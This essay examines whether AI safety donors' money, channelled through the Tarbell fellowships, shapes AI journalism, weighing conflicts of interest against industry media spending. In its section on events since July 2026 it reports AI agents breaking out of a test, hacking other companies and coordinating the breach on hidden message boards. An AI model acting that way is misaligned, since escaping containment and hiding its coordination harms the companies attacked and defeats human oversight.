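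No one disputes that Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and that Moskovitz invested alongside him, but their current holdings are much less clear. Amuse on X reports that in 2025 Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a non-profit. It does not name the non-profit or say whether the couple kept other shares. It also gives no figure for Tallinn's current holding, or for any company or trust through which he might own it. If the couple moved all their shares, Dossier's description of Moskovitz as a major shareholder would be out of date.

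If the report of the transfer is correct, a rise in Anthropic's value would enrich the non-profit rather than the couple, since American charities cannot pay profits to their founders. The couple would presumably still influence how it spent the money, and some of it could go to AI safety groups, perhaps including Tarbell. Tallinn would profit personally if he still owned shares in his own name, though he might give the profit away.

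In theory, the sums are large enough to provide a motive. A 5 percent rise in a $500 million stake would be worth $25 million, more than the $23.1 million Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell. But a couple of dozen reporters, working for editors who do not answer to Tarbell, seem unlikely to produce that gain reliably. The couple also do not act like people who mainly want to get richer. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $8 billion on Coefficient Giving's advice, about 16 times the estimated value of the stake.

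The order of events also counts against the charge. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so they probably invested in the company because of their views on AI rather than adopting those views to protect the investment. Not all the policies the AI safety movement favours would help Anthropic, either. Rules for frontier laboratories would bind it too, and it has built its reputation on safety, so a story about a broken safety promise could hurt it more than its rivals.

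None of this removes the conflict of interest. Tarbell would refuse money from an AI laboratory, but a large shareholder in a laboratory has much the same interest in its success as the laboratory itself. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, told Tani that AI could accelerate science and economic growth but might pose unprecedented risks, and that leaders of all political persuasions shared this view. In the remarks Tani quotes, she did not address the conflict or mention Anthropic.

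### The press campaign of 2025 and 2026

The Washington Examiner published its review in late 2025, around the time Tani began asking about Tarbell, and his article followed on December 7. Dossier's attack came after Open Philanthropy changed its name. By August 2026 Fox News was reporting on Tarbell's disclosure rules, and Amuse on X returned to the subject after the Huang story. Tani had noticed that critics of effective altruism were singling Tarbell out, and that OpenAI and its allies had become more aggressive towards the press. But there is no evidence that OpenAI arranged any of these articles. Their timing does not prove coordination, and neither does the fact that several fellows' stories appeared in the same week.

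The articles vary a good deal in accuracy. The Examiner found that AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects but gave no counts. Its list of angles popular with AI safety advocates included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. Many people outside the AI safety movement worry about these things, and a technology reporter without a grant would probably cover most of them. The Examiner also pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, so editors have a reason to publish them whoever pays the reporter.

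Dossier says that Tarbell, by its own public accounting, pays an average of more than $7,600 for every article it funds. Dossier doesn't show how it calculated this figure, but the figure is plausible as the size of an average story grant. Grants ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 in 2025 and now go up to $20,000. At $7,600 each, the 2025 budget of $350,000 would have paid for about 46 grants.

The figure is misleading as a price per article, though. A grant can support a whole series, and the reporter's expenses come out of it. A freelancer who spent two months on an investigation for $7,600 would earn at a rate of about $46,000 a year before expenses. The figure also cannot include the fellows' ordinary work, because a fellow on $75,000 who published one story a week during a nine-month placement would cost Tarbell less than $2,000 a story.

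Dossier's account of the donors' beliefs is less reliable than its arithmetic. It calls their outlook a "degrowth" ideology, yet Open Philanthropy funded *The Argument* partly for journalism on economic growth. Dossier also says Moskovitz had directed more than $70 million to Democratic causes by 2022. That is fair evidence of his party politics, but Dossier does not connect the donations to any story a fellow wrote.

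Amuse on X is more careful with funding figures. The grants it lists from Coefficient Giving add up exactly to the total in Manifund's database, and one of them, made in February 2026, accounts for nearly two-thirds of everything Tarbell has received. The newsletter also says that Tarbell now lists Longview Philanthropy among its donors of $1 million or more, but neither Manifund nor Civic Tech Guide lists Longview. Either Manifund's total is at least $1 million too low, or Manifund has recorded the money under the name of one of the wealthy people Longview advises.

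### The critics' own interests

OpenAI was the subject of the story it complained about, and it competes with the company in which Tarbell's donors invested. It has hired Democratic political staff to lobby in California and Republicans to lobby in Washington. It also does not object in general to outside money in newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft gave $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits to support local news. Outlets including *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and *The Seattle Times* each got $500,000 to employ an AI fellow for two years. Those fellows look for ways to make local news profitable and do not report on AI, which is an important difference. An editor who depended on the money might still hesitate to upset OpenAI.

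Many accelerationists invest in AI companies or work for them, so regulation could cost them money. The Amuse on X article openly says that its writer had a grant application rejected, which is a reason for resentment. Dossier uses Tarbell largely to attack a Democratic donor. These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, just as the shares in Anthropic are a reason to check the donors' claims. OpenAI was still right about the missing disclosure at NBC.

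It is harder to attribute Tani's doubts to self-interest, although Semafor had dropped its own Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025. He understood why struggling newsrooms wanted the fellows. But trust in the media was at a record low, and he thought editors "may want to think twice" before taking reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on one of the world's biggest stories. He saw the fellowships as part of a wider weakening of the traditional separation between journalism and revenue. Many outlets now take a cut of the sales of products they recommend, for instance, and independent creators sell their own advertisements while writing about companies. A leading thinker on ethics in non-profit media declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

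Tani's objection would hold even if the coverage were perfectly fair. If readers learn from a note added later that one of a story's subjects helps fund the reporter's employer, they may trust the next story less, however accurate it is. NBC could have avoided the problem by publishing the note with the story.

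## The view that funding shapes coverage without instructions

Some media scholars think the argument over firewalls overlooks most of donors' influence on journalism. A donor who never speaks to an editor still decides which jobs and projects exist. Honest reporters in those jobs will produce stories that would not otherwise have appeared, while subjects without a donor get no added coverage. This difference is a selection effect, because it comes from who and what donors fund, not from instructions.

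This view assumes no hidden motive, so it is less hostile than the accelerationists' case against Tarbell, but it is harder to rebut. Tarbell can say that it never assigns stories, but it can hardly deny that its money changes the news. In *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, the charity asks for donations to pay for stories that "would otherwise go unreported." The disagreement is over which stories those are and whether they displace other coverage.

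### Choosing the subjects

The most detailed research on this concerns foreign news. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Scott, Bunce and Wright conducted 74 interviews in 2017. They spoke to representatives of ten foundations and nine intermediaries that pass foundation money on to journalists, and to 47 people at 13 non-profit outlets. They chose international news because it rarely pays for itself, so the effects of donors' money should be easier to see there.

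The foundations generally did not try to influence content directly, and some went out of their way to avoid it. One foundation refused to approach newsrooms because it feared editors would agree to work that did not interest them. Foundations and editors talked until they found "areas of alignment", which could take a year and in one case took almost three. They usually agreed on a grant for a theme, which suited both sides because the foundation could claim to be advancing its cause and the editor could still choose the stories.

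The themes nevertheless changed the news without foundations having to tell editors what to neglect. Outlets tended to interpret events in terms of a funded subject, such as health, or to give less coverage to events outside it. Human trafficking, land rights, global health and development attracted the most support, while human rights, humanitarian aid and press freedom attracted less.

Themed grants are also common in the United States. Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 129 funders of journalism for Media Impact Funders, a network of media donors, and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Their report, *Journalism and Philanthropy*, found that 74 percent paid for reporting on a specific topic or problem, and 57 percent had paid for news in areas where they were also trying to influence policy or public behaviour. The report argues that the risk grows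 when the reporting covers a single topic on which the funder also campaigns, or when a newsroom lacks a mix of funders. Tarbell covers a single topic, and its main donor also funds groups that work on AI policy.

In AI coverage, the first half of this mechanism is easy to see, because Tarbell publishes the subjects it wants covered. A newsroom with a Tarbell reporter will almost certainly run more stories about AI than it would without one. It is much less clear that other subjects get less coverage as a result. Scott and colleagues wrote that very few of the outlets they studied would survive without foundations, and those outlets had to divide a small staff among their themes. Bloomberg, by contrast, gains a reporter without giving up one of its own. Scott and colleagues expected weaker effects in parts of journalism that depend less on foundations. A newsletter with a handful of staff,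 or a desk that runs entirely on a $500,000 grant, would be closer to the outlets they studied.

### Recruitment, training and contacts

Donors can also influence coverage through who applies for fellowships. Opportunities for Africans, a website that lists fellowships, reposted Tarbell's 2022 call for early-career journalists "intent on improving the world." The call mentioned global poverty and existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Tarbell expected many fellows to already have a passion for one of its areas of interest, and said it would put potential ahead of experience.

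Tarbell's founder posted the next call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum under his username. In *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, Cillian_ (2023) looked for people with a deep understanding of AI and considered newsroom experience desirable but optional. He also argued that journalists could "lead the public debate" on AI, which he thought might pose a catastrophic risk. Applicants were probably more worried about AI than the average technology reporter, and would have needed no instructions to write about its dangers.

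The careers of early fellows fit this explanation. In an appeal to donors, Tarbell described one fellow who had joined *Time* and expected to cover global development, another who had joined Semafor to cover nuclear policy and national security, and a third who would write about risks from AI. A fourth was writing about intimate partner violence for the *New Yorker*. Three of these four subjects are long-standing concerns of effective altruists, as one would expect if Tarbell attracted people who already cared about them. However, four people are far too few to prove that it did.

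Reporters in every newsroom tend to choose beats they care about, but at Tarbell a donor with views on the subject pays for the recruitment. The effect is probably weaker among the experienced reporters it now hires as senior fellows, who have had years to form habits in other newsrooms.

Training can also narrow coverage by giving a whole cohort the same reading and the same people to call. Tarbell's 2024 fellows were to join a study group on AI governance and the technical basics, and attend a two-week summit in Oxford. According to Manifund, Tarbell's operations director, Sawyer Bernath, used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and sits on the boards of FAR AI, an AI safety research group, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. A fellow could get an introduction from a colleague to an expert on losing control of AI systems, but may have to look harder for an expert on faulty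 welfare software.

If this mechanism mattered, fellows at different outlets would quote the same few institutes more often than other technology reporters do. Some of these sources would share a donor with the reporter. As an example of how far such indirect ties could extend, Tani recalls a 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", funded fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Senate Democrats. A Tarbell reporter could call one of those offices for comment without either person realising that the same foundation helped to pay them both. These contacts exist, but only a count of the sources in published stories could show how much fellows rely on them.

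### Thinking about the next grant

Journalists who depend on grants may also try to guess what a donor would like. The best evidence comes from *The New Advertisers* (Ferrucci and Nelson, 2019). Ferrucci interviewed 37 full-time journalists at 30 American non-profit outlets between 2015 and 2018, and then seven employees of five foundations that fund journalism.

All but one of the journalists mentioned grants that came with an expectation to use some new technology. One said that for a time foundations would fund anybody who promised to use virtual reality. Others complained about audience engagement exercises that did not suit their stories, or about travelling to conferences to advertise the foundation's work. One recalled learning that "if someone was paying us to do something, we did it no matter what." Foundation employees worried that newsrooms were less willing to report failed experiments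 than successful ones, because a failure might cost them their next grant.

The study gives little support to the charge that donors choose the news, though. In their own summary, quoted by Nieman Lab (2020), Ferrucci and Nelson wrote that foundation funding "did not push journalists to pursue or avoid specific topics." The funding instead put pressure on how journalists worked. The findings probably differ from those of Scott and colleagues because the donors had different aims. The American foundations mostly wanted to rescue the news industry, while most of those in the foreign news study wanted to advance a cause. AI safety donors are more like the second group. Ferrucci and Nelson also recorded only what journalists perceived, and they warn that their results do not generalise to the whole profession.

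The survey by Preston and colleagues covers more newsrooms, but in less depth. About three-quarters of the newsrooms said that their funders' interests never entered into decisions about coverage, and around seven in ten said they never changed a story because of a funder's views. A sizeable minority would not say "never", even though it is the answer that reflects best on them. Among non-profit newsrooms, 92 percent said funders never saw the work they paid for before publication, but only about two-thirds of funders said the same. Both figures could be right, because one funder can support dozens of newsrooms and see a draft from just one of them. Foundations that fund journalism helped to pay for the survey.

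This kind of pressure can change an industry even if no journalist gives in to it. Scott and colleagues describe how outlets that would not court foundations tended to disappear. The editor of Humanosphere, which closed in June 2017, said he was temperamentally unsuited to sales. The outlets that survived were disproportionately those willing to spend time on marketing, administration and gathering evidence of their impact.

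Among journalists who cover AI, freelancers who live from one story grant to the next have the strongest reason to think about what Tarbell wants. They can get a fair idea from its preference for stories with impact, in influential publications. Tarbell may pay for another year of a fellowship, but the best outcome for a fellow is a permanent job, which only the host newsroom can offer, so an ambitious fellow should care more about impressing the editor. Tani does not report any fellow who shaped a story to please Tarbell. Confidential interviews with former fellows and unsuccessful applicants would be a better way to find out whether any did, since few reporters would admit to it under their own names.

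### Investigating a donor

The Gates Foundation is the usual example of a donor that journalists are reluctant to criticise. For *Journalism's Gates keepers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020), the journalist Tim Schwab examined nearly 20,000 of the foundation's grants, up to June 2020, and reported that more than $250 million had gone towards journalism, often for subjects the foundation works on. NPR had received $17.5 million in ten grants since 2000, all for coverage of global health and education.

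Schwab's opening example was an NPR story from August 2019 about an experiment to help poor families move to better neighbourhoods. The Gates Foundation helped to fund the experiment, and every expert the story quoted had a connection to the foundation. NPR disclosed its own Gates funding in a note. The reporter said the funding had played no part in the story and that she had also spoken to people she did not quote. She may well be right, because a foundation that pays for so much research on a subject will have ties to many of the experts a reporter would be likely to call.

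He also found that Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation that received Gates money, had examined claims related to Gates in 16 cases. It challenged the foundation in only one of them, and mildly, over an employee's tweet that a child dies of malaria every 60 seconds, when the correct figure was every 108 seconds. But many false stories about Bill Gates were circulating, and a fact-checker with no Gates money would have rejected those too.

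Reluctance is hard to study because it leaves little evidence. Robert Fortner, a freelancer who has investigated the foundation, told Schwab that he mostly avoids offering articles to outlets it funds. The articles he never proposed would not appear in those outlets' archives. The foundation also contacted editors directly while Fortner and a colleague were investigating it, which it described as normal media relations. OpenAI similarly complained to NBC, so a company or foundation can pressure editors without funding their newsroom.

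Schwab chose his examples and had no comparison group. He acknowledged that outlets with no obvious financial ties to the foundation also tended to report on it favourably, and that NPR sometimes covered it critically. His article is good evidence of how much the foundation gave and how it restricted the money, but weaker evidence that the money caused the friendly coverage.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Gates Foundation is in the news much more often than Coefficient Giving. A reporter who wanted to protect Coefficient Giving would have few chances to do so. Anthropic is a better test, and the fellows' critical scoops about it count against the simplest version of the charge. It would be stronger evidence if newsrooms that take Tarbell's money also investigated the AI safety movement's lobbying or its payments to people who work in Congress.

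NPR will now be an interesting case because its Power and Influence team could reasonably examine how billionaires on both sides of the AI debate try to shape policy, including those whose money supports Tarbell. The $250,000 grant is one-seventieth of what Schwab found NPR took from Gates, and NPR could presumably manage without it.

### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

AI ethics researchers, who study the harm that AI systems already do, argue that the AI safety movement's money draws attention to speculative catastrophes and away from people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job or a welfare payment, or wrongly identified as a suspect. Even if every story about human extinction were accurate, the public could still get a distorted idea of which problems are urgent.

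Most of Tarbell's priorities, such as jobs, lobbying and government use of AI, involve things that are already happening. Roush published the June 2026 list for story grants and the October list for the $10 million fund, and neither mentions extinction or loss of control. The October list does include "AI's transformative potential", which leaves plenty of room for speculation.

The objection still has some force. The October list no longer names government and military use as a separate area. In its appeal for story grants, Tarbell wanted reporting on "current & future harms from frontier models", but the software that scores welfare claimants or job applicants is often much older and simpler than a frontier model. The Pulitzer Center, by contrast, runs an AI reporting network that supports investigations of predictive and surveillance technology in policing, medicine, social welfare, criminal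 justice and hiring. A reporter with a story about a faulty welfare algorithm would probably do better to apply there. Tarbell's grants seem to favour stories about companies at the frontier, whether the harm is present or future. However, a priority list shows only what a funder invites, and its actual awards could lean further in either direction.

Concern about catastrophe crowds out present harms only if it also takes money or attention from them. It probably takes little money, since donors who support Tarbell because they fear an AI catastrophe would otherwise be more likely to fund safety research than investigations of welfare software. A newsroom that gains a reporter does not have to drop its story about police surveillance, though its front page has limited room for stories about AI. Fear of a future disaster might make today's errors seem trivial to readers, or it might make them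 more suspicious of AI in general. The objection is most plausible for policymakers, because a legislative committee that spends its few AI hearings on catastrophic risk has less time to discuss the algorithms its own government uses.

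## The view that industry money and events matter more

A fourth view is that AI safety donors' money has only a small effect on AI news, although the donors' supporters and critics both tend to assume the effect is large. Policymakers also hear about AI from lobbyists, television, campaign advertisements and the AI companies themselves, and a newsletter and a couple of dozen fellows add little to that. AI companies and their investors spend far more on media than the AI safety movement does. When AI fills the news, as it did in September 2026, the cause is usually an event that every outlet covers, whoever pays its reporters.

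### What the AI industry pays for

In July 2023, OpenAI committed $5 million to the American Journalism Project, a charity that funds non-profit newsrooms, and promised it up to $5 million in credits for OpenAI's software. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), OpenAI has since added another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years. The project passed grants from the first deal to 31 newsrooms, which built tools for fundraising, translation and data analysis. Nieman Lab reported that OpenAI and Microsoft split the cost of the Lenfest Institute's programme for AI fellows, each giving $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits.

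These deals include $15 million in cash, less than the $26 million donors have given Tarbell. They also include $13 million in credits, which probably cost the companies less than that to supply. Counting the credits at face value makes the two totals roughly equal, so the industry's lead comes from other kinds of spending.

Content licences, which let an AI company use a publisher's articles, involve much larger sums. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*, an opinion article, puts OpenAI's deal with News Corp at up to $250 million over five years, and its deal with Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, at about $13 million a year for three years. Most publishers keep their terms secret, so these figures are less certain than those for the grants, which OpenAI announced itself. If News Corp receives the full amount, it gets $50 million a year, nearly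 twice what Tarbell has received since 2022.

In April 2026 OpenAI bought an outlet of its own, the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a talk show that streams for three hours every weekday. The reported price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026). The show had 11 staff and made $5 million from advertising in 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman's OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*. The show expected $30 million in 2026, but it will now close its advertising business, which leaves it dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) promised the hosts would keep control over their choice of guests and editorial decisions. It also said the show would report to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, and that it wanted to use the team's marketing skills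 outside the show.

Other industry money goes into politics. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched with $100 million for campaign donations and digital advertising. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An allied non-profit, Build American AI, says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. *Transformer* has a stake in this dispute because Tarbell publishes it, but the spending figures come from Google and Meta.

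Payments to online creators are harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles. Most of the articles favored the AI industry, for example by defending chip sales to China or attacking "AI doomers". Tracking codes in the links pointed to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

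The codes are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they do not show who hired it. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, reports no conclusive link to Nvidia. The Midas Project, which publishes *Model Republic*, is an AI safety watchdog, so it too has an interest in the findings.

Technology investors also own news outlets. The venture capitalist Michael Moritz provided most of the initial money for the San Francisco Standard, which now has 63 staff, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going 'AI-native'*. *David Ellison's CNN Challenge Is Already Here* (Katz, September 2026) described CNN as soon to be Ellison's. He already runs Paramount, the owner of CBS, and his father co-founded Oracle, which sells computing power to AI companies.

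### Why the sums are hard to compare

| Who pays | What for | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety donors | Tarbell's fellowships, grants and *Transformer* | 2022 to September 2026 | $26 million |
| AI safety donors | Video channels and online creators | Since at least 2022 | No total known |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | 2023 and 2026 | $10 million, plus up to $8 million in credits |
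| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute's AI fellows | 2024 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits |
| OpenAI | New local editions of Axios | 2025 | Not published |
| OpenAI | News Corp licence | Five years | Up to $250 million (reported) |
| OpenAI | Axel Springer licence | Three years | About $39 million (reported) |
| OpenAI | Purchase of TBPN | April 2026 | Low hundreds of millions (reported) |
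| Leading the Future's backers | Campaign donations and advertising | From August 2025 | $100 million at launch |
| Unknown clients | Influencers hired through Urban Legend | 2025 and 2026 | Not known |

The industry amounts in the table total more than $500 million, around twenty times Tarbell's income. But hardly any of that money pays for reporting on AI, so the ratio greatly exaggerates the industry's advantage in news coverage.

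OpenAI pays publishers a licence fee to use their articles, and they receive it regardless of how their reporters cover the company. OpenAI would have some leverage when a contract came up for renewal, but mainly over executives. The Contrarian argues that licences make newsrooms financially dependent on the industry they cover. That could be true of a small publisher, but News Corp takes in more than $8 billion a year, so even $50 million would be well under 1 percent of its revenue.

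The fee has not kept News Corp's reporters away from awkward subjects either. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile from News Corp's *Wall Street Journal*, gave plenty of space to a researcher who accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives." One article does not rule out gentler coverage elsewhere in the company.

Grants for newsroom tools probably give OpenAI even less influence over coverage, since they do not pay for articles about AI. OpenAI's deal with Axios comes closer to funding coverage, because it helped launch local editions in cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Axios discloses the deal and says it has editorial independence. Its article *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to "shape the public conversation on AI", an unflattering description that suggests the deal did not soften the article.

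Political advertisers control every word of their message, but the message may have little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, and Gober won the nomination. Such advertisements can help decide who becomes a policymaker, which is a more direct power than any newspaper story has.

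A reporter's salary is a much smaller payment, but all of it funds AI coverage in an outlet that readers already trust. A dollar spent on a Tarbell fellow therefore probably changes more AI coverage than a dollar spent on a licence. But the host outlet's editors still decide what to publish, while an owner can replace the editors or close the outlet. OpenAI's purchase of TBPN is thus the strongest form of leverage in the table, despite the promise of independence. Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent. This gives OpenAI a good reason to keep its promise, at least until the show damages the company.

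The industry is also divided over regulation. Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a political group that opposes Leading the Future. A total for "industry money" that included this donation would count support for AI regulation as spending against it.

### Events since July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own agents had hacked other companies. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* says the first breach looked much worse after outside researchers reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had planned it on hidden message boards.

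Jacob Coxon, the researcher in the *Journal*'s profile, resigned from Anthropic in early September. In a post on X, he warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. X counted more than 170 million views of the post within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him.

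Newsrooms did not need a grant to cover these events. On September 14, ABC and NBC led their evening news with AI. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026) accused the two networks of echoing hysterical fears and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. CBS News is a Tarbell partner, while ABC is not known to have hosted a fellow. If donors' money were the main cause of alarming coverage, CBS should have been more alarmist than ABC. But CBS belongs to Ellison's company, which could also explain the difference, and a conservative media critic's judgment of one evening's news is weak evidence for any theory.

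Brett Neely, who supervises NPR's Power and Influence team, said in NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story* that Coxon's resignation had raised the pace of work and the demand for AI stories from both the audience and NPR's own programmes. He did not think it had changed how his team covered the subject. The team had aired a basic explanation of why people fear for humanity. It had also examined the outside evaluators that AI companies were promising to let in, who complained that they had too little time to test the models.

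Neely spoke in the week NPR announced its Tarbell grant, so the surge began before the grant became public. Someone comparing NPR's output in spring 2026 with its output a year later would probably find many more AI stories, and could easily credit Tarbell with an increase that Coxon and OpenAI's agents had caused. The same problem affects every newsroom that received its first Tarbell money that autumn. The evaluators story also shows that NPR was already doing the kind of reporting Tarbell wants to fund, though the grant may pay for more of it.

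The interviewer asked Neely whether his team ever looked like the "doomer desk", and he replied that AI's disruption was already visible while many of its benefits were still theoretical. An accelerationist would disagree with that judgement, but Neely could have reached it without a donor's influence.

### What small sums could still do

Who is in an outlet's audience may matter more than how large it is. TBPN has only about 70,000 viewers per show, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Buys TBPN*. If OpenAI paid $200 million, it spent nearly $2,900 per viewer, presumably partly because the viewers included founders and investors. Tarbell is taking a similar approach with *Transformer*, which is aimed at officials, at a tiny fraction of the cost. If even a few hundred of the right officials rely on the newsletter, comparing total spending will badly understate Tarbell's influence. However, OpenAI's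 purchase shows only that one company believed in this approach, and TBPN's viewers are not mainly policymakers.

Large sums can also achieve little. Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First Action, dismissed Build American AI's list of supporters as "vaporware". He is a rival, but a list of people who clicked on an advertisement is weak evidence of a movement.

Funded reporters could also affect how people understand events that the reporters did not cause. Neely admitted that his team did not immediately grasp how serious the Hugging Face breach was, and took a few days to respond in a way he was happy with. The information had come out in fragments and was hard to follow. A reporter with months of training in AI might have understood it sooner, and other journalists often repeat the first clear explanation of a confusing event. But the training might equally have led that reporter to see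 the breach as an AI takeover when it was partly a failure of ordinary computer security.

People with ties to AI safety donors helped interpret the breach, but they did so as researchers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the August report, used to work at Open Philanthropy. She wrote in her newsletter that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." OpenAI had brought in the outside researchers, so their findings would have reached the press even without Tarbell.

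Coxon's resignation is harder to explain by events alone. He told the *Journal* that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Researchers at non-profits quickly spread his message, and some of those groups have funders connected to effective altruism. Supporters of faster AI development therefore saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot. But others had resigned with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 why he had left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 because "the world is in peril". AI safety groups could have promoted them just as eagerly. The summer's hacking incidents better explain why people listened to Coxon, although the non-profits may have helped his post spread faster.

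Outlets could also choose which aspects of the events to stress. On September 14, the day ABC and NBC led with the danger, Donald Trump called the push for caution a "hoax". The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* records that several Fox hosts followed him. Sean Hannity compared the warnings to Democratic claims about global warming, and Laura Ingraham was reminded of the early months of COVID. Party politics explains this difference in coverage much better than grants do. Tarbell's fellows are more likely to affect coverage in newsrooms without a settled position on AI, where an editor has to decide whether a breach like the one at Hugging Face is a story about machines escaping control or about one company's carelessness.

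## Does the funding change what is published?

Reporters whom Tarbell pays to cover AI will write more about AI than they otherwise would have. It is harder to find out whether they write about it differently, because nobody can observe what an outlet would have published without the donor's money. Researchers have to look for a close substitute to compare with what it did publish.

### How to look for an effect

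One option is to compare a reporter's work before and after the funding starts. The Tarbell Center's placements start in September, which gives a clear date for the comparison. But the youngest fellows have little earlier work to compare, and a reporter who moves from a local courts desk to an AI post at Bloomberg also changes subject, editor and readers when the funding starts.

A funder's influence can be easier to judge when the funding ends than when it starts. When *Understanding AI* took over Kai Williams's salary from Tarbell, his editor, subject and readers stayed the same. If he expressed as much worry about AI in his articles afterwards, the source of his salary probably had little effect on that worry. Tarbell could still have influenced the coverage by choosing him in the first place.

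Researchers could also compare how a newsroom's coverage changes after a fellow arrives with the change at a similar newsroom that never had one. Suppose the share of a host's AI stories that stress danger rose from 30 percent in spring 2026 to 45 percent in the autumn. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in between, so much of that rise might have happened anyway. If the share at the similar newsroom rose from 30 to 42 percent, only the remaining 3 points of the host's increase could be due to the fellow. Editors who want a fellow were probably already planning more AI coverage, so the best comparison would be a newsroom that interviewed Tarbell's candidates but ended up without one. Similarly, applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship would be a good comparison group for fellows.

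The quickest method is to compare funded and unfunded stories about a single event, because every reporter then has the same news. The people classifying the stories should not know who wrote or funded them. They would record which aspect each story stresses, whom it quotes, how firmly it states unproven claims and whether it recommends a policy. An alarming story is not necessarily biased, since a story about AI agents hacking a company ought to be alarming.

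All these designs need a lot of stories. Suppose 30 percent of unfunded AI stories stress danger, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 40 percent among funded ones. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, that takes about 350 stories in each group. According to Amuse on X, Tarbell now has 24 working fellows. If each wrote two stories a week, they would produce 350 in under eight weeks.

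Stories by the same reporter tend to resemble each other, so ten articles by one fellow provide less information than one article each by ten fellows. If the correlation between two stories by the same reporter were 0.2, 24 fellows could provide no more information than 120 independent stories (24 divided by 0.2), however many articles they wrote. With a comparison group of the same size, a study of one cohort could then reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 70 fellows, or three cohorts of the present size.

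The analyses critics have published do not isolate the effect of funding. The Washington Examiner's review included no counts. Kevin Bass, a researcher who has been investigating what he calls the "Anthropic Network", counted fellows' articles about one scandal but did not compare them with articles by unfunded reporters.

Pulitzer Center fellows could serve as a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announces nine journalists on five continents, who each get up to $25,000 and ten months to investigate subjects such as data centres, government algorithms and surveillance. But the Center has its own view of AI, and in the same announcement it accuses large technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives." Comparing its fellows with Tarbell's would show how the two funders differ,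 but would be little help in judging how either group differs from reporters with no funder.

### The Huang affair

Coverage of Nvidia is one place to look for an effect. Tarbell, which receives money from AI safety donors, funds journalists who cover AI, and Nvidia has opposed limits on chip exports to China that Anthropic supports. Comparing stories by Tarbell-funded reporters with other stories in the same outlets could show whether their coverage of Nvidia differs. A difference wouldn't prove that the funding caused it, since reporters already worried about AI may be more likely to apply to Tarbell.

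The reporting began more than a year earlier. In September 2025 the *New York Times* was asking Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang carried a secret for more than a year*, the newspaper's reconstruction by Mickle, Swanson and colleagues. American investigators suspect that some of the chips reached China, which the firm denies. The *Times* published its first article on Megaspeed that October, according to *The Nvidia Coup, the Great AI Battle*, a Common Dreams opinion piece sceptical of the whole scandal. The October article dealt only with chip purchases.

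On October 29, 2026, the *Times* reported suspicions that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese spy. Amuse on X counts six reporters on that story and says none was Tarbell's. Huang told Bloomberg the same day that his dealings with the former executive had been "completely normal." On November 6, the *Times* reported more about what American officials believed about her. On November 8, Huang admitted to an affair, widely thought to be with her, and Nvidia's board announced an investigation while expressing confidence in him.

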